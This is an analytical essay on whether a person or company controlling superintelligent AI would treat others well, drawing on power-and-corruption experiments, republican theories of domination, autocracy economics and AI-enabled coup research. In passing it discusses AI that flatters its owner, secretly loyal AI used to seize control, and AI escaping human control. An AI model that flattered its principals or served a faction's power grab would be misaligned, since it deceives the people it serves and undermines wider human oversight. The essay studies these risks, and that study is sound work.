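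He argues that rulers treat people worse the more power they have over them. Leopold II was a good king to the Belgians while his agents terrorised the Congolese, so his character alone cannot explain the difference. But Leopold also had more to gain in the Congo, and he may have felt less attached to its people, whom he never visited. *The interplay between social identification and social power within groups* reports that powerful people feel more responsible for others when they identify strongly with their shared group.

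Herd blames the rubber trade for Leopold's cruelty and points out that a ruler with a superintelligence would not need rubber. Cousin_it answers that people can also suffer because a ruler has no use for them. The early United States did not need the labour of Native Americans and drove them out. Herd replies that it wanted their land, while a ruler who could settle other galaxies would have plenty. Cousin_it then asks why such a ruler would spend his surplus on humanity when he could create other beings that pleased him more. Even a ruler who meant well might force his religion on everyone, or try to cure gay people.

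They disagree most sharply about whether a ruler would want an honest adviser. Cousin_it thinks rulers want a yes-man, and cites the US government's demand that Anthropic's AI place no restrictions on it. A flattering AI could lead its owner to think ever more of himself and less of everyone else. Herd replies that a superintelligence would flatter the ruler only if told to, and that he would remember having told it. But Herd concedes that people avoid anyone who raises painful subjects, and that this will tempt rulers to ask for flattery.

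Mao Zedong's conduct supports cousin_it here. In 1959 his defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the Great Leap Forward, the campaign that was wrecking Chinese farming. Mao dismissed him and continued the campaign, and tens of millions of people died in the famine. He may have acted partly from fear of a rival, as Herd would expect, but he also gained nothing from hearing the truth because he punished people for telling it.

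### Comfort, admiration and the adviser's influence

One reader of the debate objected that comfort breeds complacency. People often examine their lives because something has gone wrong, so a ruler with endless entertainment might never feel the need. The reader imagined a three-year-old who gets whatever he asks of an AI and whose mind matures only if he requests it. That child, the reader argued, would probably not grow into the best version of himself.

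Herd seems to rely on the ruler eventually asking for moral guidance. If the chance that he asks is 1 in 10,000 each day, he is about 97% likely to ask at least once in a century. But the reader pointed out that he might first make a request that permanently prevented this, such as ordering the AI never to contradict him. If the daily chance of that is 1 in 1,000, he has only about a 9% chance of asking for guidance first, and having centuries to reflect would not help him after a permanent mistake.

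Herd replied that the ruler need not become a philosopher. If he wished other people even slightly more good than harm, he could just tell his superintelligence to make their lives better. It would then provide food and medicine, but he could still misjudge what makes a life better.

Another reader observed that many people today are physically safe and still worry about what others think of them. A secure ruler might therefore try to control culture to be admired. Herd agreed this was a real concern, though he thought the easiest way to win admiration would be to give people what they want. He added that a ruler could have the AI make everyone think highly of him, and thought this need not be very harmful. But doing so would silence the critics who, in Herd's own account, are supposed to help the ruler improve.

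How the AI puts things could also steer him. A superintelligence might encourage him to resolve contradictions in his beliefs, as Herd hopes, or it might truthfully tell him that he would be happier as a Confucian or a Scientologist. Experiments described by SPSP, a society of social and personality psychologists, suggest that this influence could be strong. Feeling powerful made people cheat more if they had first thought of points in favour of cheating, and less if they had thought of points against it. Power seems to have made them more confident in what they were already thinking. *Power Moral Clarity and Punishment in the Workplace* (2015) proposes that people who feel powerful see less ambiguity in moral questions and punish apparent offences more severely. Such a ruler would be hard to correct once he had formed a view.

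### Who wins power, and what the contest does to them

Acton's saying conflates three effects. Ruthless people may be more likely to seek power, the struggle to win it may make them worse, and holding it may make them worse still. Herd largely accepts that ruthless people have an advantage and that the struggle makes them worse. He denies only that holding power securely would worsen them further.

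The evidence on who seeks power is mixed. The economists Rema Hanna and Shing-Yi Wang found that Indian students who appeared to cheat in a dice game were more likely to want government jobs. In Denmark, where officials have little chance to take bribes, other researchers found that honest students were more drawn to public service. If people seek office partly for what they can gain from it, control of a superintelligence would tempt the unscrupulous more than any office does today.

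People sometimes win power by being considerate. In *The science behind why power corrupts*, the psychologist Dacher Keltner (2016) describes a paradox in which people gain influence through the esteem of their peers, and power then wears away the qualities that earned it. Herd also notes that people often gain power because others trust them. But a chief executive who took control through secretly loyal AI systems would not need anyone's trust.

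Herd believes that fewer than 1% of people are sadistic towards most others, but that such people are more common among the powerful. If 1% of people were sadistic in this way, and sadists were ten times as common among those who might gain control, the risk of a sadistic ruler would be about 10%, the top of his range.

Decent people might refuse to take over, leaving others to do it. Herd thinks an AI could change their minds by telling them, perhaps correctly, that holding back might lead to human extinction or a permanent dystopia. The same argument would be just as useful to an unscrupulous person who wanted to justify taking over.

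Experiments offer some support for Herd's view of what the struggle does to leaders. In 2010 the psychologists Jon Maner and Nicole Mead reported five studies in which leaders mostly acted in their group's interest. But when leaders could lose their position, those with a strong desire to dominate withheld useful information and excluded skilled members who might replace them. This behaviour disappeared when the group was competing with a rival group. So leaders behaved better when they were secure, as Herd predicts, but also when they faced an outside competitor, which an unchallenged ruler would not have.

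### Leaders who could take their followers' money

In real life, it is hard to tell whether power made a ruler selfish or selfishness helped him win it. An experimenter can separate the two by assigning power at random. Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues did this with business students in Switzerland (*Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, 2015).

In their first experiment they recruited 478 students and picked 162 at random as leaders. Each leader made one anonymous decision about how to share money with one follower or three, who sat in the same room and had no say. By default, a leader with one follower got 220 points and the follower got 190. A generous option cost the leader 10 and gave the follower 20, while a selfish option gave the leader 50 and cost the follower 60. Some leaders also had a very selfish option, which gave them 150 and cost their followers 180 in total.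 The estimated chance that a leader would choose either selfish option rose with both kinds of power:

| | Without the very selfish option | With the very selfish option |
|---|---|---|
| One follower | 39% | 59% |
| Three followers | 61% | 78% |

The second experiment tested whether leaders would break a rule they had endorsed. Before anyone knew who would lead, the students said what a responsible leader should do, and only 3% chose the selfish option. Then 168 leaders, who all started with one follower, each made 15 decisions in three stages of five. The researchers gave 72 of them two more followers in the second stage and the very selfish option in the third. Among leaders who had not endorsed selfishness, 47% of those without extra power avoided it throughout the last two stages, compared with 19% of those who gained power.

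Leaders who scored high on an honesty questionnaire took less at first, but Bendahan and colleagues found no sign that honesty protected them from the effect of gaining power. That effect was strongest in leaders with high testosterone.

These results count against Herd in one respect. The leaders faced no retaliation from followers and could not be deposed, so fear cannot explain why they became greedier. But the researchers increased temptation along with power. Most of the rise in selfish choices came in the third stage, after the more lucrative option appeared. Adding followers also spread the loss, so each of three followers lost 20 points instead of one losing 60. Bendahan and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made taking the money feel less harmful.

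*Does Power Corrupt the Mind?* (2019) varied the same two kinds of power. Leaders with more followers used less principled moral reasoning, and having more options let leaders act on self-interest.

In the Swiss experiment, the leaders whose power did not grow behaved much the same throughout fifteen rounds of unthreatened power. The estimated chance that they would act selfishly in all five rounds of a stage was 14% in the first stage, 13% in the second and 15% in the third. Herd, however, has decades or centuries in mind.

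### Whether good character protects a leader

The management scholar Katherine DeCelles and her co-authors reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Does power corrupt or enable?* (2012). They measured people's moral identity, meaning how important it was to them to be caring, fair and generous. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Why Power Corrupts*, they then asked some of 102 undergraduates to write about a time they had felt powerful, and others about an ordinary day. Each student could take up to ten points from a shared pool of 500. Taking more improved the student's chance of winning $100, but if the group took too much, nobody could win.

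Students who had written about an ordinary day took about 6.5 points regardless of their moral identity. Of the students who had recalled feeling powerful, those with a weak moral identity took 7.5 and those with a strong one took 5.5. A survey of 173 working adults found a similar pattern. Among those with a weak moral identity, assertive people were more likely than passive people to admit having cheated their employer in the past week, but among those with a strong moral identity, assertive people were less likely to.

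This suggests that power brings out a person's existing character. That would help Herd's case if most rulers were decent to begin with, but it would make the selection of rulers even more important. The finding is hard to reconcile with the Swiss one, in which honesty did not protect leaders from the effects of power. The American students only remembered having power, while the Swiss leaders had it and could make real money from it. A ruler would be closer to the Swiss leaders' position.

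A larger review, Zhang and Wei (2023), combined 132 samples from 95 articles. It found that people with more power behaved less ethically, while people with more status (respect from others) behaved more ethically. Part of the link between power and unethical behavior could arise because unscrupulous people seek power, so the review does not settle how power changes its holder.

*The effects of state power on prosocial behavior* (Zhu, He and Sun, 2024) reviewed experiments that made people feel powerful for a short time. Across 106 results covering 14,871 people, it found no significant overall effect on helping, giving or cooperating. But when others could see what they did, people who felt powerful were more generous than those who did not, by 0.75 standard deviations. When nobody could see, they were less generous by 0.37, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance.

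Only 23 of the results are relevant to this contrast, all from samples classed as Eastern. The published tables also contain errors, including negative effects with entirely positive confidence intervals, and they may count two experiments twice. If the pattern holds, though, much of powerful people's generosity depends on their wish to look good. A ruler who could control what people knew about him or thought of him would then have less reason to be generous.

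Wanting respect does not always make people behave better. In experiments with 824 people, *Elevated power promotes prosocial behavior more than elevated status* (2025) found that those in powerful roles were more willing than those in respected ones to help others when doing so would hurt their own reputation. Respected people may follow the rules to protect their reputation, and avoid unpopular good deeds for the same reason. For example, a ruler who craved admiration might feed everyone but refuse to admit a mistake.

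### From a laboratory game to absolute power

None of these experiments gave anyone power over another person's life. The participants were mostly students, their power lasted minutes or hours, and they knew that researchers were recording what they did. Many only wrote about power. *The behavioral theory of approach-inhibition of power* (Wei and Jiao, 2025) reviewed 154 papers and found that having power made people feel powerful, which made them bolder, but also directly made them more cautious. Studies that create only the feeling may therefore exaggerate how reckless power makes people. However, if people with real power are cautious because they have something to lose, a perfectly secure ruler would not be cautious.

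Wealth in the laboratory was also limited, and Herd expects a ruler's wealth to make the biggest difference. There is slight evidence that prosperity makes people kinder. In *Wealthier people are slightly more prosocial, according to large meta-analysis*, Kara-Yakoubian (2025) reports that a review of earlier studies found people of higher social class slightly more likely to be generous or cooperative. But even the richest people today live in a world of scarcity and still compete with one another.

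The model that Bendahan and colleagues used helps show what Herd's prediction depends on. In it, a leader breaks a rule when the gain outweighs the guilt, and power reduces the guilt. Suppose taking money from a follower is worth 50 to a leader but would make him feel as bad as losing 60, so he leaves it alone. If power cuts the guilt to 30, he takes the money. But if he is so rich that the money is worth only 1 to him, even guilt of 2 is enough to stop him.

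Herd assumes that secure power would reduce a ruler's gains from mistreating people faster than it reduced his guilt. The experiments cannot test this, because the leaders in them always had something to gain. The assumption seems plausible for money and land, which a ruler could have in abundance without taking them from anyone. But a ruler who wanted everyone to share his religion would gain as much by forcing them as he would today, and if power had also reduced his guilt, he would be more likely to do it.

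## The case that nobody should hold such power, however benign

Herd and his critics argue about how a secure ruler would treat people. Republican philosophers (named for the Roman Republic, not the American party) object to such a ruler even if Herd is right, because they think people who live at someone else's mercy are unfree however well he treats them. The best known of these philosophers today is Philip Pettit of Princeton.

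### The kindly master

The Romans' usual example was a slave whose gentle, gullible owner let him do almost anything. Pettit explains to Mounk in *Philip Pettit on What It Means to Be Free* that the Romans still counted this slave as unfree, because he could do as he liked only while his owner allowed it.

A slave who learns to flatter his owner may live better, but he is still a slave. Many people think that being free means being left alone. By that definition, a slave whose owner leaves him alone is freer than one whose owner whips him, and he becomes freer still as he learns to keep his owner happy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* points out how odd that sounds.

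Republicans therefore define freedom as the absence of domination. *Digital Domination* (2025), which applies the idea to AI, quotes Pettit's 1996 definition, under which one person dominates another to the extent that he can interfere, "with impunity and at will", in choices the other is in a position to make. Pettit (2026) explains in *Domination and Subordination* that interference includes removing an option, penalizing it, or deceiving someone about it. A dominant developer might be able to shut down a hospital's systems, triple a government's bill or have its models mislead a minister. It would dominate all of them even if it never did any of these things.

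American colonists made a similar complaint in the 1760s. Parliament repealed the Stamp Act, a tax they hated, but declared at the same time that it could tax them whenever it wished. The English writer Joseph Priestley observed that a power to take one penny from the colonists was also a power to take "the last penny they have". A government that depended on a dominant developer's generous terms would be in much the same position, even if it correctly predicted that the terms would stay generous.

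Pettit accepts that people have more to fear from a ruler who is likely to turn on them. But he thinks they also have a complaint about the power itself, however unlikely its use. Some critics reply that this is just a complaint about the risk of interference, and that what people want is security against it. If they are right, a developer that was certain to behave well would wrong nobody by holding such power. Pettit answers that a reliably kind master is still a master, but this will not persuade anyone who doesn't already share the intuition that having a master is wrong in itself.

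Republican theorists can also argue that dependence changes how people behave. Pettit's test of freedom is whether people can look one another in the eye without reason for fear or deference. A minister whose tax office ran on a dominant developer's systems would have reason to avoid criticising the company in public, even if the company had never threatened anyone.

### Power that answers to the people under it

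Pettit does not object to all interference. Suppose Andrea gives Bob the key to her drinks cupboard and tells him to return it only if she asks a day in advance. When she begs for the key at midnight and he refuses, he interferes with her choice, but on her instructions. Pettit thinks a state can tax and imprison people without dominating them if they share equally in controlling it.

He says this requires citizens to stop the state from trapping them inside its borders, singling out people it dislikes, or making whatever laws it pleases. They need a constitution, independent courts, elections and the freedom to protest. If the system works, someone who loses a dispute over, say, a new prison near his house has good reason to blame bad luck rather than officials' ill will.

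A dominant developer could try to meet the same standard by publishing rules on who gets access and applying them equally to every country. But if it could rewrite the rules whenever it liked, its customers would still depend on its goodwill.

Powerful people sometimes let others check their power. When Pettit began teaching in America, his power over his students shocked him, so he told them that an independent examiner would review any complaint of unfair treatment. Such a check is harder to set up when nobody can enforce it. Mounk recalls that the philosopher John Stuart Mill wanted to renounce the power that English law gave him over his wife, but the law did not let him. A developer stronger than any court might find its power just as hard to give up.

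### Whether anyone can escape domination

Simpson (2017) argues in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* that nobody could ever be free in Pettit's sense. He imagines a slave with three masters, any two of whom can overpower him together, though none can do it alone. If one master wants to attack and the other two refuse, the slave is plainly at the mercy of those two. If all three are kind, two would have to change their minds before he came to harm, but he is still safe only because they choose to leave him alone. Pettit says that goodwill does not make anyone free, so this slave must be unfree too.

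Simpson thinks everyone is in this slave's position. He describes a young Dalit, a man from the lowest group in the Indian caste system, who draws water from a village well that upper-caste families also use. The man has a knife and could fend off one attacker, but not several. If all the villagers sincerely reject caste, he can stop worrying, but only their convictions protect him.

Pettit might reply that a crowd with no common plan has no power over anyone. Simpson answers that Pettit himself relies on the people to resist a government that ignores them. If citizens can unite against a state, they can also unite against a neighbour, and if they can't, the state dominates everyone. Simpson concludes that freedom has to rest partly on other people's virtue.

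Pettit (2026) distinguishes a group that can already act from one that might form later. Racist customers in a café dominate a newcomer if they all know they would back one another up, whereas people who have never thought of joining forces do not. Pettit compares citizens to drivers, who avoid collisions together by following the rules of the road but have no shared plan for attacking cyclists. The comparison works less well for elections, since a majority can vote for a party that promises to persecute a minority, and then the courts may be the only obstacle. Moen (2023), in *Freedom and its unavoidable trade-off*, thinks republican freedom may be possible but finds its demand for protection too vague to tell.

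If Simpson is right, republicans cannot condemn a dominant developer merely because people would depend on its goodwill, since people already depend on one another's. But they would depend on the developer's goodwill much more. Villagers who wanted to attack someone would have to find willing partners, any of whom might refuse or warn the victim, while a chief executive with obedient AI systems might not need to persuade anyone.

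### Whether exposure to power is the real wrong

The philosopher Niko Kolodny doubts that being exposed to someone's power is wrong in itself. In *Individualism, Systematic Domination, and Democratic Representation* (2025), he calls the worry about domination an "unstable amalgam" of people's desire for protection from attack and their objection to ranking beneath someone else. He thinks slavery and caste are objectionable largely because they make some people inferior to others.

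For Kolodny, only individuals can rank above or below one another in this sense, so a company cannot be anyone's superior, though the people who run it can. Pettit takes Kolodny's view to imply that a powerful person can stop subordinating others by declining to use his power or take advantage of it, which might seem to excuse a chief executive who never used his. Pettit's example is Nora in Ibsen's *A Doll's House*, whose husband has legal power over her. If he felt only goodwill toward her and regretted having the power, Kolodny's complaint would disappear, but Pettit's would remain until the law changed.

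However, Kolodny also counts people as subordinate if they fear someone's power or feel grateful that the person has not used it. Many people living under a dominant developer would feel one or the other. Kolodny objects less to power that is brief, narrow or easy to escape, but a dominant developer's power would probably be none of these. So he would have his own reasons to object to that power.

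Kolodny and Pettit differ more over the remedy. Kolodny thinks officials can hold great power without making others inferior if, among other things, they use it for impartial reasons and answer to the public. Pettit complains that Kolodny does not make clear whether officials must be forced to meet these conditions. If voluntary compliance is enough for Kolodny, a scrupulous developer could satisfy him by behaving well, though that would never satisfy Pettit.

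Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, considers the argument that people should not want even a friendly superintelligence to exist, because it would dominate them. By the same reasoning, he says, they should hope there is no God, since nobody could stop God from interfering in their lives. Yet many people, including some who don't believe in God, wish that God existed.

Luck's comparison with God is a good reason to doubt that domination is always bad enough to outweigh everything else. But the God he has in mind is perfectly good and cannot want to do anything immoral, which nobody could say of a company's directors or whoever replaces them.

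### Whether spreading the power would be worse

If nobody should have this much power over others, one response is to give advanced AI to everyone. Herd worries that somebody would then use it to make a weapon.

Suppose that one person in a million would release an engineered virus if they could. If 10,000 people can make one, the chance that somebody releases it is about 1%. If ten million can, a release is almost certain. Suppose also that a single ruler would have a 5% chance of becoming a tyrant. If a release and a tyranny were equally bad, spreading the capability would be the greater risk once more than about 51,000 people had it. That number would be higher if tyranny were worse, for instance because people could recover from an epidemic but not from a permanent dictatorship.

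The problem is real, even though the numbers are invented. It does not refute Pettit, because he has no reason to want everyone armed. He thinks even a mugger briefly dominates his victim, so anyone who could start an epidemic would dominate everyone it might kill.

A republican could instead propose keeping dangerous systems in a few places and dividing control of them, for instance with the digital keys that Bostrom suggests. But the keyholders might collude. Somebody would also have to watch for people building such systems in secret, and that surveillance would itself be a great power that could be abused.

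Another possibility is to concentrate power for a limited time. In emergencies the Roman Republic appointed a dictator for up to six months, and for centuries dictators stepped down. Then Sulla took the office without a time limit in 82 BC, and Julius Caesar became dictator for life in 44 BC. Both had armies loyal to them. A time limit on a dominant developer's power would need someone able to enforce it.

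### What AI leaders say about their own industry

Some of the people building advanced AI have made arguments close to Pettit's. In September 2017 the founders of OpenAI, then a non-profit, were discussing how to set up a company, and Elon Musk wanted control of the new company. His co-founders Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman reminded him in an email that OpenAI was meant to prevent an "AGI dictatorship". They shared his fear that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's DeepMind, might create one, and said it was therefore a bad idea to give Musk a position in which he "could become a dictator" if he chose to.

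Musk had told them he did not want to control the final AGI. They objected because he would still have been able to. But they were also bargaining over a company they hoped to help run, and less control for Musk would have meant more for them and Sam Altman. Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI made the email public years later.

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay from January 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, included AI companies among those who might abuse AI. He admitted that this was awkward for the head of an AI company to say. He noted that these companies have huge data centres, know their models better than anyone and can influence millions of users. He was more worried about the Chinese Communist Party, and that ranking suits Anthropic, which has Chinese competitors. His warning about AI companies is more credible because it applies to his own, but candour about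 the risks also helps Anthropic present itself as the responsible choice.

In August 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the podcaster David Senra that he feared a handful of companies or people would end up controlling AI. Wheatley (2026), in *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered in too few hands*, quotes him as saying that "the right approach is for people to deeply control the future". Altman also worried about AI escaping human control, but thought this fear could lead people to give up too much liberty for safety.

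Wheatley takes this as a dig at Amodei, who wants governments to have more power over AI. Altman has an obvious interest in opposing rules that could delay OpenAI's products. The company also keeps its most powerful models closed, though it has released two others for anyone to download and run. Altman's wish for people to control the future does little to establish who could overrule OpenAI. Sutskever and Brockman had raised the same question about Musk.

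## Whether a dominant developer would still need other people

Rulers have almost always needed peasants to tax, soldiers to fight and clerks to keep accounts, so most looked after these people at least well enough to keep them working. A dominant AI developer might treat the rest of the world decently for the same reason, even if its leaders were neither kind nor afraid of punishment. But it would need other people less as its AI systems took over their work, and this reason would weaken.

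### The bandit who settles down

In *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993), the economist Mancur Olson explained why even a selfish ruler may look after his subjects. He got the idea from reading about Feng Yu-hsiang, a warlord in 1920s China who taxed his territory heavily and kept much of the money. Most people there apparently still preferred him to the roving bandits he fought.

A roving bandit takes all he can carry, because the next bandit will get whatever he leaves. Villagers who expect this produce little, which leaves little to steal. A bandit who holds a territory and keeps other thieves out does better by taking only part of each harvest, since the villagers then have a reason to plant again. He also gains by keeping them alive and by building anything that increases the harvest enough to repay him in taxes. Olson called this stake in what people produce an encompassing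 interest, and compared such a ruler to a rancher who protects and waters his cattle.

The comparison offers limited comfort, because a rancher would not go on feeding a herd that gave him neither milk nor meat.

### How much a selfish ruler takes

*The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule* (McGuire and Olson, 1996) turned the idea into mathematics. In a simple version, people produce 100(1 − *t*) when the tax rate is *t*, so they produce 100 if they pay no tax and nothing if the ruler takes everything. The ruler's revenue is 100*t*(1 − *t*), which peaks at 25 when the rate is 50%. At 60% he would collect only 24, because people would work less.

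If the ruler also owns businesses that earn a share *s* of all private income after tax, his total income is 100[*t*(1 − *t*) + *s*(1 − *t*)²]. The tax rate that maximises it is (1 − 2*s*)/(2 − 2*s*). With a 20% share, his best rate is 0.6/1.6, or 37.5%. He collects slightly less tax than before, but his businesses more than make up for it. With a share of half or more, his best rate is zero.

| Ruler's share of private income | Best tax rate | Output | Ruler's total income | Everyone else's income |
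|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 20% | 37.5% | 62.5 | 31.25 | 31.25 |
| 50% | 0 | 100 | 50 | 50 |

This version leaves out the cost of public services. McGuire and Olson proved more generally that a majority governing a democracy will not use taxes to enrich itself at the minority's expense if its members earn a large enough share of the country's income.

A developer could be in a similar position without the power to tax. A fee of a percentage of its customers' revenue would work like the tax, and shares in their businesses would work like the ruler's private income. A developer that owned half of every business using its AI would gain nothing by overcharging them.

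On this reasoning, a company might become less greedy as it grew. Olson pointed out that a typical American lobby represents less than 1% of the country's earning capacity, so it has reason to keep seeking favours until society loses at least a hundred times what the lobby gains. Each of today's AI companies earns less than 1% of world output, so it has as little reason as a lobby to care about such losses.

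But if AI systems did most of the work, a developer could own half the economy and lose almost nothing when wages collapsed. Its stake in output might then give it little financial reason to protect people's livelihoods.

Olson's ruler also has to expect to stay in power, or it has no reason to hold back. If a farm would sell for 100 and yields 8 a year in tax, a ruler who expects to last twenty years does better to leave it with its owner and collect 160, while one who expects to be gone in a year does better to seize it. Ikenberry, however, thinks a victor concedes more when it expects its advantage to fade. The two views are compatible, because Ikenberry's victor will still be a country afterwards and wants rules to protect it, while Olson's departing ruler expects to lose everything. A developer about to lose its lead might seek fair rules if it expected to survive as an ordinary company,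 but its leaders might take what they could if they expected ruin.

### How much he spends on his subjects

Suppose people produce 2*a*√*G* when the ruler spends *G* on their schools, roads and hospitals, where *a* is their productivity. The square root means each extra unit of spending adds less output than the one before. If the ruler takes half the output, he keeps *a*√*G* − *G* after paying for the services, which is highest when *G* = *a*²/4.

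With *a* = 10, he spends 25, people produce 100, and he takes 50. His last unit of spending adds 2 to output and 1 to his own income, so he has no reason to spend more. In general, a ruler who takes a fraction *t* of output spends until one more unit would add only 1/*t* to output. The country as a whole would be better off if he spent 100, but he would bear the full cost and get only half the benefit.

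If *a* falls from 10 to 1, his spending on people falls from 25 to 0.25, a hundredfold drop for a tenfold drop in productivity. People's own income, the half he leaves them, falls from 50 to 0.5.

A dominant developer could come to need other people less even if they stayed as good at their jobs. Its need for them depends on how much they add to its income, and that falls if AI systems can do the same work for less. They might still add enough to be needed if computing power stayed scarce, because the developer would use its systems for the most valuable work and gain from having people do the rest.

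Both calculations assume a ruler with no concern for others. A ruler who cared even slightly might give away a tiny part of an enormous fortune, as Herd expects, no matter how little people produced. But the ruler would be giving out of kindness and could stop without losing anything.

A developer might also ignore people it could not profit from. Olson notes that hunter-gatherers had little reason to keep slaves, because captives produced too little beyond their own food to justify guarding them. However, a developer that had no use for people's work might still want their land and electricity for its data centres.

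### Why an elected government might give up

An elected government could try to provide what the developer no longer did. *The Natural Economic Advantage of Dictatorship over Democracy* (Azfar and McGuire, 2001) gives a reason to doubt that this would work. It studies what happens when an autocrat and a democratic government tax the same people.

Suppose a developer takes half of everyone's income, as in the first row of the table, and has stopped spending on public services at the point where one more unit of spending would add 2 to output. If the government then raises 1 in extra tax to spend on these services, citizens pay that 1 and lose another 1 because the tax discourages work. The spending adds 2 to output, but the developer takes half of that. Citizens therefore lose 2 and get back only 1, so they would be better off without the extra tax and spending.

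Azfar and McGuire prove that, in these conditions, a government devoted to its citizens would levy no taxes and provide no services. They suspect that it would then lose support and eventually disappear. The result assumes that the government cannot change how much the autocrat takes. A government that could tax the developer would avoid the problem, but a dominant developer could refuse to pay.

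### The supporters a leader cannot afford to lose

Real leaders always need somebody's support, unlike Olson's ruler, who answers to nobody. Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues (2002) built selectorate theory on this need for support in *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders*. The selectorate is everyone with a formal say in choosing the leader, such as the voters in a democracy or the members of a ruling party. The winning coalition is the smallest group whose support the leader needs to stay in office.

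In one example, a leader can spend $1,000 on a public good worth $20 to each person, or divide the money among her supporters. If she needs ten supporters, each would get $100 and prefer the money. If she needs a hundred, each would get only $10 and prefer the public good. At fifty supporters, the two options are worth the same to each of them. A leader who needs many people's support therefore has a selfish reason to govern for everyone.

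When the selectorate is large, a leader can keep her supporters loyal with smaller rewards and have more left for herself, because a supporter who defects to a challenger is less likely to get a lasting place in the new coalition. If the leader needs ten supporters and only twenty people are eligible, a defector has a 50% chance of a lasting place. If a thousand people are eligible, the chance is 1%.

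Companies also have winning coalitions, the people whose support a leader needs to stay in power. Meta's formally consists of Mark Zuckerberg alone, since he controls most of the shareholder votes. But a chief executive still needs the people who could bring the work to a halt, as OpenAI's staff threatened to do when the board dismissed Sam Altman. If AI systems replaced those people, the coalition might shrink to one person, who could keep all the rewards.

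### Governments that live on oil

Some governments already need little work from their citizens because they rely on income from oil, minerals or foreign aid. *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, 2008) found that when such governments faced a threat of revolution, they cut public goods and were more likely to become more authoritarian. Governments without this income provided more public goods and became more democratic.

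Bueno de Mesquita and Smith argue that a free press and the right to assemble make people more productive but also help them organise a revolt. A ruler who depends on taxes loses money by suppressing these freedoms, while one who depends on oil loses much less. A ruler who depended on the output of AI systems would be in the same position as the one who depends on oil.

A ruler who does not depend on citizens' taxes, such as the king of Saudi Arabia, may still give them money when he has reason to fear their anger. In early 2011, as revolts spread through the Arab world, Saudi Arabia banned demonstrations and promised its citizens about $130 billion in housing, jobs and other benefits. A ruler guarded by loyal machines would have less to fear. But easy income does not always corrupt a government that people could already hold to account. Norway was a stable democracy when it found oil in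 1969 and has remained one.

The wider evidence for selectorate theory is disputed. A 2003 book by the theory's creators reported that governments with larger winning coalitions spent more. Clarke and Stone (2006) re-examined the book's tests in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*. When they controlled properly for democracy and national income, the result reversed, and most of the book's other important findings disappeared. Morrow, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2008) accepted the statistical criticism but still maintained that coalition size predicts how much leaders provide for the public.

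The theory is also hard to apply where power does not follow formal rules. *Power Tool or Dull Blade?* questions whether "selectorate" and "winning coalition" mean much in dictatorships that have no working procedure for changing leaders. A developer that could ignore its board would pose the same problem.

If Clarke and Stone are right, the number of supporters a leader needs does not fully explain the benefits of democracy. Some political scientists stress the attitudes and habits of people who live in democracies. Leaders raised with those habits might keep respecting other people after they no longer needed them, but nobody has tested this on leaders who needed no one.

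### Workers who would not refuse

In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson and colleagues argue that AI systems loyal to a dictator could free him from depending on soldiers, officials and workers who might refuse his orders. Strikes would lose their force if machines could do the strikers' work, and he could eventually replace even the people who had helped him into power.

Davidson and colleagues do not think AI systems will be this loyal by default. They expect strong pressure to make military and government systems obey the law, but they worry that a determined leader or a war could override that pressure. They recommend that governments buy military AI from several suppliers and prevent any one person from directing enough of it to seize power.

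Rose Hadshar, a co-author of *AI-Enabled Coups*, told 80,000 Hours that work gives ordinary people leverage because a ruler can lock them up but cannot take their ability to work and use it himself. The need for willing helpers also makes it harder to carry out plans that most people find abhorrent. Hadshar expects AI to remove this limit, but says she would not be very worried about extreme concentrations of power if AI became no more capable than it is now.

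AI would weaken the limit that needing other people places on power, but that limit has never been very strict and has often failed. King Leopold's rubber companies found enough armed men to terrorise the Congo. Olson observed that determined autocrats can survive while inflicting terrible suffering, because each subject bears the full risk of rebelling but gets only a tiny share of the benefit.

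### Chips, electricity and a state to guard them

A developer that needed no human staff would still need chips, electricity and data centres, and a state to protect them. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measured how few suppliers there are at each stage, using an index that competition authorities apply to mergers. The index is the sum of the squares of the suppliers' percentage market shares. Four equal firms score 4 × 25² = 2,500, and a monopoly scores 10,000. American authorities consider a market highly concentrated above 1,800.

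| Stage | Index | Suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Use of leading AI models | about 1,150 | About a dozen |
| Cloud computing | 1,410 | Several large firms |
| Fast memory for AI chips | 4,174 | Three firms |
| Advanced packaging, which joins chips and memory | 8,100 | One firm does nearly 90% |
| Gallium, a metal used in electronics | about 9,800 | One country produces almost all |
| Machines that print the most advanced chips | 10,000 | One firm |

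AI developers are much easier to replace than the firms that supply the chip industry. Akimitsu argues that these suppliers have power mainly because they can refuse to sell. Most of what they sell makes up so little of the final cost that even a steep price rise would hardly matter.

How quickly a refusal took effect would depend on what was refused. A data centre stops as soon as it loses power, but a ban on selling chips to the developer would work slowly, because the developer would keep the chips it had. If a tenth of the remaining chips failed each year, 59% would still be running after five years. If better software also doubled what each chip could do every year, the developer's total capacity would grow by 80% a year (0.9 × 2 = 1.8), so the ban would slow its growth without stopping it.

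Dependence on a few suppliers also protects only a few people. In selectorate theory, the suppliers and the host state would be the developer's winning coalition, the group whose support it needs to keep power, and a small coalition takes little to keep loyal. The Netherlands, home of the firm that makes the chip-printing machines, could demand good terms for its citizens. A country that supplied nothing would have to rely on the Dutch or somebody else to bargain on its behalf.

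### How long the dependence would last

Nobody can reliably predict when a developer could manage without other people. In April 2025, Davidson and colleagues wrote that many researchers and industry leaders thought AI could plausibly surpass human experts within five or ten years. They acknowledged broad disagreement about when, or whether, this would happen.

Physical work may take longer to automate. Davidson and colleagues cite a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run and that mass production could cut this to less than $1. The lower cost would undercut almost any wage in a rich country, but robots would need to improve a great deal to match people at every task.

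Factories also take time to build. TSMC announced its first advanced plant in Arizona in May 2020 and began mass production there in late 2024, even though it had experienced engineers and could buy its machines from established suppliers. A developer with millions of AI engineers might build a plant faster, but it would still have to buy the chip-printing machines from the one firm that makes them or learn to make them itself.

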